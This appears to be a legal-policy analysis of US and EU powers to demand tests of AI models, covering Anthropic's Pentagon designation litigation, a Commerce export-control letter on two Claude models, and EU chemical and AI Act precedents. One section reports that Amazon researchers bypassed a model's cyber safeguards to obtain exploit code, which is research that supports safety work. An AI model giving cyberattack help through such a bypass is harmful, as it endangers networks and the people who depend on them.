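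The majority gave the Pentagon similar latitude on urgency, holding that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the designation instead of before. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as holding that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the secretary's decision. That reasoning makes it hard for any supplier to win on procedure, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision can nearly always say that an earlier hearing would not have changed it.

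The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Henderson, who wrote the *Vinyl Institute* opinion, dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". The word follows sabotage and malicious functions in a list, and she applied the common rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

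The National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off its software when a customer fails to pay. Under the ruling, that company could count as a supply chain risk because it can deny the government access. The majority would presumably answer that the secretary must still find the exclusion necessary. But that requirement restrains him very little if a court accepts his finding as readily as this one did.

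Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Any appeal from her August order would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

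### Why the results differ

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | Best explanation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic pose a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would commit sabotage | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks | Wording of the statutes |
| Were milder measures unavailable? | The Pentagon never showed that it had considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break | Deference |
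| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the Pentagon had to act quickly | Deference, and an urgency finding made only under section 4713 |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | To end a contract dispute | Different inferences from much the same events |

The two statutes are worded differently, which explains the courts' most important disagreement and means both could be right on this question. The D.C. Circuit itself contrasted "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 with "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713, and it accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive.

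Lin wanted proof that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon's choice was reasonable. Neither the statutes' wording nor the evidence explains this disagreement, since both statutes require almost the same finding and both courts were looking at the same dispute and the same few days of decisions. Lin's approach is closer to *State Farm*, in which the road-safety agency lost because it had not considered an obvious alternative. The D.C. Circuit majority's approach is easier to defend for a military choosing its own equipment than for a regulator controlling what a company sells to the public.

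The standard for the hypothetical order, "may present an unreasonable risk," does not refer to motives, so the agency would not have to show that the developer meant harm. But the agency should not rely on the D.C. Circuit's tolerance of thin reasons, because a developer based in San Francisco could sue in Lin's court. The hypothetical law leaves out the TSCA provision that sends challenges straight to a court of appeals.

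### What the agency should record before it acts

The order of events matters as much as the content of the findings. For the hypothetical order, a sound file might grow as follows. The dates and documents are invented:

| Date | What the agency puts in the file |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Published criteria for choosing which models to test |
| 9 March | Its request for the developer's logs and its offer of a binding agreement |
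| 16 March | The developer's logs and its refusal of the agreement |
| 18 March | A staff analysis of the risk, the missing information and each milder measure |
| 19 March | The draft order and reasons, as sent to the developer |
| 26 March | The developer's objections and the agency's answers |
| 27 March | The signed order, followed by the public announcement |

The criteria are the agency's best protection against a claim of retaliation. Under the test Lin used, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the developer has criticised the administration, the agency can answer by showing that it applied the same criteria to every developer. If the agency had left alone a rival whose model also completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, it would need a reason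 for the difference and should record that reason before anyone asks.

The person who writes the risk analysis should not also negotiate with the developer. Michael did both, and his account of the danger depended partly on how the negotiations had gone. An AI agency that has just failed to get voluntary access could easily make the same mistake by treating the developer's refusal as evidence that the model is dangerous, when the refusal supports only the finding that existing information is insufficient.

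The agency needs a sentence or two on each realistic, less intrusive alternative. It might write that it rejected 20 more attempts by the developer because the developer would not agree to test the safeguards. A court can check that explanation against the letters in the file, which it could not do with Hegseth's bare statement that no less intrusive measures were available.

Sending out a draft goes beyond what TSCA requires for a test order, and a developer that sees the draft could release the model before the agency signs. Lin accepted in her order that the government can act first when notice would defeat the purpose, as when it freezes the assets of a suspected terrorist group that might otherwise move them. The agency could ask the developer to promise in writing not to release the model for the five working days. If the developer refuses, the agency has a documented reason to sign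 at once and hear objections afterwards.

### What the agency gains by invoking national security

The agency could rightly say that a cyberattack on essential services is plainly a security matter. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that courts would then be more willing to accept the agency's choice of measure and a late hearing. The agency might also find it easier to keep the order in force during the lawsuit. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Anthropic designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI. A developer that stood to lose $3 million from a delay would have a much smaller financial claim than Anthropic, which expected to lose billions.

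But the court also relied on an active military conflict and the Pentagon's responsibility for its own systems. The hypothetical order concerns a product for 40 million customers. A civilian agency would have to explain what security expertise it has and why this model requires it. It also could not rely on the urgency clause in section 4713, because section 4 of TSCA has no equivalent.

The D.C. Circuit has not always accepted claims of urgency without proof, even for security designations. On 18 August 2026, in a case brought by Hesai, which is on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", it held that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. The court left the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected the error. Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the September ruling conflicts with the court's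 earlier decisions on due process. If the full court agrees, an agency will need specific facts to justify acting before the company can respond.

Invoking security also makes the government's other conduct relevant. If the agency calls a test urgent, the developer will ask how long the government took to act on the previous model's results. This kind of comparison hurt the Pentagon most in California, because it was negotiating with a company it had called a threat. A testing agency is less exposed, since it claims only that a model may be dangerous. Other departments can keep using the developer's existing models, and even plan to buy the new one, without contradicting a finding that the new model should be tested first.

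## Orders that courts may not review for their reasons

A government can sometimes block access to an AI model without a testing statute and without having to defend its reasons in court. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The department did not order a test, but on the day it withdrew the restrictions, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced future models.

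### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item. Commerce has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

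This letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of its regulations, the department can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

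Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Nor did he explain why a risk from a few countries required a licence for Canadians. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The controls would last until the department replaced or cancelled them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

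### Two accounts of the bypass

Anthropic learned more from conversations with officials than from the letter. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

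Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including eight it named, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

The two sides agree that the bypass existed but disagree about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the more specific evidence, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. The government does not appear to have published any tests of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis,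 he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the original safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, because strong safeguards can still fail in one place. A court applying *State Farm* would still have expected the department to explain why it restricted these models when others could apparently do the same.

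Under Judge Wald's reading of TSCA, Amazon's report would probably have been enough to order a test. It documented a case of someone getting past a model's safeguards, which is the kind of evidence the hypothetical order lacked. But one bypass of disputed importance is much weaker support for taking a product away from people already using it.

### How the department lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). He added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards, but gave no details (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the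 controls on both models. His published explanation cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also published four undertakings:

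- to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

It is unclear how much of this the government demanded, and Anthropic presented part of it as a continuation of earlier cooperation. Even so, the promise of early access is close to what the hypothetical order would compel. The department obtained that promise without the findings an agency would need to defend such an order in court.

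OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, CNA reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer that declines voluntary testing therefore has to consider that it might receive a similar letter.

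### What the Export Control Reform Act removes

Section 4821 of the Act, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts the department's work on export controls from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. This exemption is broader than the one in the Defense Production Act because it also covers the sections on judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a court to cancel the letter on the ground that Lutnick ignored the evidence about other models or explained himself badly.

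The Export Administration Act of 1979, which the 2018 Act largely replaced, contained the same exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, described licensing decisions under the older law as "final and unreviewable" (ACUS). Congress also stated in that law that the department should publish proposed controls for public comment where practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000), but section 4821 contains no such statement.

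Companies can still bring two kinds of claim, because courts heard them long before the APA existed. One is that an official acted without statutory power. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the Commerce Department found a man liable for export offences after an administrative law judge had cleared him. The 1979 Act let the department "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision and made the department's order final. The D.C. Circuit held that it could still decide whether those words allowed the department to reverse an acquittal, and that they did not.

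A claim that an agency exceeded its statutory authority has become harder to win. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that a challenger must normally show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. An ordinary misreading of the law might not be enough. Justice Kavanaugh compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. *Loper Bright* would also be less help than usual, because the Court based that ruling on section 706 of the APA, which section 4821 makes inapplicable.

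The other claim is that the government has violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA but could argue that it was unconstitutional. Courts do not read a statute to bar such arguments unless it says so clearly, and section 4821 does not mention the Constitution.

| Objection to an is-informed letter | Likely prospects in court |
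|---|---|
| The department ignored evidence or gave poor reasons | None, because the APA's tests do not apply |
| It skipped a step that the export statute requires | Possible, if the statute is clear enough |
| It claimed a power that the statute does not give | Possible, but difficult after *NRC v. Texas* |
| It punished a company for its speech or denied it a fair hearing | A court can decide the constitutional question |

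Anthropic might have used either constitutional argument. It could have claimed that the export letter was part of the same campaign as the supply chain designation, although Judge Lin had not yet ruled that the designation punished the company for its speech. Its fairness argument would have been stronger. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself. A report by Amazon researchers was presumably unclassified when they wrote it, yet Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The government would answer that the danger was urgent and that the daily meetings afterwards gave Anthropic a chance to respond.

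### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The main statutory question was whether the department can treat the use of an AI model over the internet as an export. Its regulations count the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably count as an export. But Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers receive only the model's answers.

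The department previously took a narrower view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

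One defence the department could offer is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of Claude's answers, a process called distillation, so access can eventually transfer some of the model's abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the department does not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

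Rozenshtein suggests the other defence, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use an item such as equipment for cyberattacks. This defence fits the government's fears better. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models, not on dangerous answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

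The letter was best justified in covering Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may handle the weights. That coverage may also have been its least useful part, because the company might have needed those employees to repair the safeguards. The department exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

Section 4817's interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires an interagency process and a period for public comment. Kessler said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but a challenger could argue that this section allows them only for technology that has already been through the process. The government would reply that an interim control is of little use if public comment has to come first.

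Section 4817 also prohibits controls on anything described in section 1702(b) of title 50, which includes "informational materials" such as publications and films. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats that protection as a limit on economic sanctions but not on export rules, though the text of section 4817 suggests that it does limit controls under that section. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on section 1702(b) when he suspended a ban on downloading TikTok. It is far from certain that a model's answers qualify as informational materials, particularly answers that help someone attack a network. But section 4817 contains the specific kind of prohibition that *NRC v. Texas* requires, so an argument based on it may be better than one about the meaning of "export". The department could then rely on its military intelligence rule instead, though that rule is hard to extend to every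 foreign national in the world.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for litigators, sued over the letter in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, filed in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic did not sue. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion described its loss of Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the letter exceeded the department's statutory powers, and also raised the point about informational materials.

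The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court ruled on any of the arguments, so neither the government nor the next developer to receive such a letter will have a precedent on AI models to cite.

A developer also has good reasons to negotiate instead of suing. The department can restore access within days, while a lawsuit may take months and could antagonise the officials who decide on the licence. If every company negotiates, a judge may never review the department's reading of the law.

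### Speed and secrecy

The best argument for acting by letter is speed. The EPA took two years and eight months to make its test rule for cumene. If the bypass had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, attackers could have used it while the department collected comments. The department may also have had intelligence about who wanted to exploit the models, and publishing the details of a bypass would help others repeat it. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the letter's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual support to the fear of foreign military use.

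These arguments justify acting first and keeping the details from the public, but not keeping them from Anthropic, which already had the model and was the only company that could repair its safeguards.

They also do not explain why there is no standard. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Without answers, other developers cannot tell whether their models are at risk of the same controls or what to fix. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process with clear rules. It warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify such controls, no developer could release a new model.

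The department also treated Anthropic differently from other companies. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. OpenAI's limited launch is some evidence that officials were worried about other companies too. But OpenAI agreed to restrict a model before its full release, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that the public was already using.

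More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Defenders use these models to find flaws in their own networks, so an unnecessary restriction also harms security. A department that never has to defend its reasons has less incentive to check whether a restriction's benefits outweigh that harm.

The letter was easiest to justify on the first evening and harder to justify by the following Monday, when Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials at the department. By then the government could have written down its evidence and let someone independent examine it.

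### Showing secret evidence to a judge

American courts already handle secret evidence in other security cases. The government can show a judge classified documents that the other side does not see, and disclose the rest. The judge can then check whether the documents support the decision. This has a serious weakness for AI models, because a judge reading alone might learn that Fable 5 had found several software flaws but would be unlikely to know that cheaper models could find them too. Anthropic could make that point because it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the letter.

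It would be better to show the evidence to a few of the developer's employees or lawyers who have security clearances. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that officials who had frozen a charity's assets should have considered this, or at least an unclassified summary. Export law partly provides for such access. The Export Control Reform Act, at section 4816 in the U.S. Code, allows the President to authorise a system for sharing classified information with companies subject to export controls, and to issue clearances to the people responsible for compliance. Anthropic already had a top secret clearance, so the department might have been able to share its evidence on the day it sent the letter.

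The 1979 Act offers a precedent for hearing such evidence outside the courts. When the department accused a company of breaking export rules, it could present evidence to an administrative law judge in a closed hearing, with the company's representative present. The judge then had to write findings of fact, according to the text on Justia. The department can still appoint administrative law judges, but they give a company little protection if the secretary can overrule them without review.

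### Short emergency orders

An agency could also issue an emergency order on limited evidence and complete its findings while the order is in force. The 1979 Act similarly let the department temporarily stop a company from exporting. If the company appealed, an administrative law judge recommended a decision, which the secretary had to accept, reject or modify within five working days. The secretary could uphold the order only if it was reasonable to believe that the public interest required it to prevent an "imminent violation" of the export rules.

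Suppose the agency behind the hypothetical order also has an emergency power to delay releases, and it receives classified evidence that criminals can bypass the new model's safeguards. It stops the release for ten days and shows the evidence to the developer's cleared staff on the first day. By the tenth day it must sign a testing order with full findings, including a classified part for the court, or the developer can release the model. If a 30-day delay costs $3 million, a ten-day delay would cost about $1 million, which is modest if the danger is real. The ten-day limit also keeps the loss down if the evidence turns out to be weak.

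The automatic end date matters more than the number of days. Anthropic had to persuade the department to lift the controls, which gave officials a strong position in the negotiations over future access. With a fixed end date, the agency would have to produce findings to keep its restriction. It might instead renew the order repeatedly, so each renewal should require new evidence or a specific reason why the work is unfinished.

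Mayer Brown suggests that once the department knows which technical features concern it, it could use its existing rules to publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on its permanent list. Every developer could then read the same criteria. The department would still be exempt from APA review, but a company singled out for harsher treatment could cite the published criteria in a constitutional claim.

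## What European law requires before a regulator can demand a test

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to justify its demands on AI developers, whereas the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models without defending its reasons in court. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request information about a general-purpose AI model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Disputes over compulsory tests of chemicals are the best guide to what a court would require.

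### Reasons and proportionality

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of the right to good administration. The reasons must be clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it. How much detail they need depends on the circumstances.

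EU law treats a missing explanation and a mistaken one as separate errors, whereas *State Farm* covers both. *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2022) illustrates the distinction. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had told companies to test antimony sulphide on rats, and one of them, Tribotecc, appealed to the agency's own Board of Appeal. Tribotecc complained that ECHA had given no reasons on several points. The Board replied that the company was in fact repeating its disagreement with the reasons ECHA had given.

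The decision did lack an explanation on one point, but ECHA had sent it to the companies in a letter the same day, and the Board accepted the letter. In *Vinyl Institute*, by contrast, Judge Henderson refused to consider the EPA's spreadsheets. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Tribotecc had the letter before it appealed, while the Vinyl Institute saw the spreadsheets only after it had sued.

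The principle of proportionality limits what an EU authority may demand. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for its aim, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous. This is stricter than *State Farm*, which has no such requirement, though the difference may be small in practice. For example, Tribotecc proposed a stepwise programme of tests that would have used fewer animals, but the Board found it too uncertain to answer ECHA's questions.

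EU courts also defer to authorities on complex science. They generally look only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion.

### Data that every company must supply

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, requires companies to register a chemical if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. They must supply the data listed in the regulation's annexes, and the list gets longer as the quantity increases. If an item is missing, the European Chemicals Agency can demand it after a compliance check without showing that the chemical may be dangerous. In the US, the EPA has to justify each test it requires under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act.

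ECHA sent the antimony companies two decisions on the same day in 2020. The first followed a compliance check and required data that the law lists, such as tests for gene mutations and for harm to unborn animals. The second followed a substance evaluation, in which a member state's experts examine a chemical that has raised concern. It required a 90-day study of rats inhaling antimony sulphide, with extra measurements of their hearts and lungs. ECHA had to explain its concern about the specific chemical only in the second decision.

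The Board normally expects ECHA to ask for listed data before it turns to substance evaluation. All the companies that register a chemical share the cost of an evaluation, so a small producer could have to pay for data that only large producers owe. But the Board let ECHA run both procedures at once for antimony sulphide because the agency already had enough evidence of a potential risk.

A list also limits what the regulator can demand. The chemicals company LANXESS challenged ECHA's use of a compliance check to demand a study of harm to the developing nervous system. According to the consultancy Freyr Solutions, the Board found that the annex provision ECHA cited did not authorise such a study, though a substance evaluation might.

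### The conditions for extra tests

To demand information beyond the list, ECHA must meet conditions that the Board set out in 2015 and has applied since:

- the chemical poses a potential risk, judged from evidence of both hazard and exposure;
- that risk needs to be clarified;
- the information has a realistic possibility of leading to better risk management.

Strong evidence of hazard can make up for weaker evidence of exposure, and vice versa. The first two conditions resemble the findings TSCA requires on the risk route. The third has no equivalent there, because the EPA does not have to show in advance that a bad result would change anything.

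The ECHA Board of Appeal upheld a demand for a cancer study in mice of a chemical that had replaced the pollutant PFOA in making Teflon (*Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency*, 2021). In an earlier study, rats given the chemical had developed tumours in the liver, pancreas and testes. Chemours, which had registered the chemical, argued that the tumours came from a biological mechanism that does not matter in humans, but nobody had investigated whether this was the only mechanism. Under EU rules on classifying chemicals, tumours in a sound animal study are presumed relevant to people unless there is strong evidence that they are not. The Board held that Chemours had not supplied that evidence.

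The potential risk needed clarifying because a single rat study counted as only limited evidence under the classification rules. A second positive study could lead the EU to classify the chemical as a presumed human carcinogen. The EU could then list it as a substance of very high concern and might eventually phase it out. The Board said one realistic improvement of this kind was enough. Chemours suggested cheaper studies of gene activity, but these might have explained only the liver tumours, and no international body had validated the method.

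The Board came to the opposite conclusion about carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent. ECHA had demanded a long reproductive study in animals from the companies that registered it, including Dow and Solvay. The companies argued that one registrant's inadequate excuse for not supplying such a study did not justify making all of them produce it. Fieldfisher's *The BoA rejects ECHA's requirement for a particular study* reports that the Board found the demand disproportionate. The Board required a risk that "occurs in reality and not only theoretically", which is close to Judge Wald's threshold under TSCA. Strict controls already applied to the solvent, and ECHA could not show that they were inadequate.

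Chemours had also relied on existing controls, saying its factories kept workers' exposure extremely low. But it did not dispute that the public and the environment might come into contact with its chemical, and ECHA could name a specific restriction that was not yet in place. These two facts probably best explain why the cases ended differently.

ECHA lost another case in 2018. Under the annexes, it could demand one type of study only if there were "serious concerns" about fertility or development. Lexgo, a legal news site, reports that the Board found the agency had never evaluated whether such concerns existed.

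### The triclosan judgment

BASF Grenzach was the only company that had registered triclosan, an antibacterial used in cosmetics. In 2014 ECHA told it to test how long triclosan lasts in water, how it affects brain development in rats, and whether it disrupts the sexual development of fish. ECHA's Board of Appeal upheld these demands, and the company went to the EU's General Court.

In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA*, the General Court (2019) held that ECHA did not have to show that triclosan was toxic to the nervous system before demanding a study. BASF Grenzach had argued that the available evidence did not show such toxicity, but the study was meant to find out, and under the precautionary principle a potential risk was enough. The court also confirmed that ECHA has to establish the Board's three conditions when it makes the demand. If the company appeals, it has to show an error in ECHA's assessment,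 which requires more than a difference of scientific opinion.

The company had cited two rat studies from the 1980s. ECHA had already explained that the rats in them had not received triclosan during the critical periods before and after birth. The company did not respond to that explanation, so its argument failed. A developer that cited its own published safety report would lose too if the regulator had identified what the report left out and the developer had no reply.

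BASF Grenzach wanted the ECHA Board of Appeal to evaluate triclosan afresh, using the latest science. The General Court held that the Board only has to decide whether the appellant's arguments reveal an error. However, the Board must review decisions more closely than a court would, because it has a technically qualified member and is not limited to manifest errors. In a companion case, the court also rejected Germany's argument that the Board should not examine the science at all, according to the Board's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions*.

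An appeal to the Board automatically suspends ECHA's demand. For Chemours, this moved the deadline from November 2022 to October 2024. An action in the General Court has no such effect, so BASF Grenzach, which feared losing its European market for triclosan, had to ask the court's president to suspend the tests. The president refused because the company had not shown how important triclosan was to its business, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The deadline for the test results passed in December 2018, nine months before the court gave judgment.

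### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

The AI Act similarly separates information that every developer must have ready from further investigation of a particular model. Articles 53 and 55 set out the standard duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. All developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give certain information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, and the model in the hypothetical order used 30 times that number.

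Under Article 91, the Commission may request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a violation or show that the model may be dangerous. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

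Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, carry out its own evaluation when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate its systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult a board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a software connection) or other technical means. The request must state its purpose and reasons. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

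It is debatable whether Article 92 covers an unreleased model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer would cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission would answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Even if she is right, Article 92 does not require the developer to delay release during an evaluation. To restrict the model, the Commission would have to use its separate power under Article 93.

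### How a developer can challenge a demand

Under Article 263 of the treaty, a developer normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul a binding Commission decision. The developer could argue that the Commission lacked the power, gave inadequate reasons, made a manifest error or demanded more than was necessary. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

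In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information in a competition investigation. The Commission had asked a cement company a very large number of questions, but described the suspected infringement too briefly and vaguely to show why it needed the answers. The Court expected more detail because the investigation had already been running for more than two years. A court would probably accept less detail in a first request to an AI developer, but not in a request for source code after months of correspondence.

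AI developers have less protection than chemical companies in two respects. The AI Act does not provide for a specialist appeal board, so only judges can review a demand, and they defer on technical questions. A challenge also does not suspend the demand, and a developer that wanted a suspension would need detailed figures on what it stood to lose.

### The first requests

The AI Office began using Article 91 within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, but it did not name them (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

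The reports disagree about who received which questions. Mondaq says the more than 30 companies were those that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. It says developers of some of the most advanced models received separate safety questions, which covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Arab 48 describes all the companies as answering questions on safety. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions under Article 55. This suggests only some of the companies had to answer the more demanding safety questions.

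It is also unclear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, so it cannot ask a court to annul one. Mondaq says the AI Act has a similar category, but only for certain AI systems, and that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request. If that is correct, a reply is mandatory despite the title, and a developer should be able to challenge the request in court. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating in each request whether the company must answer.

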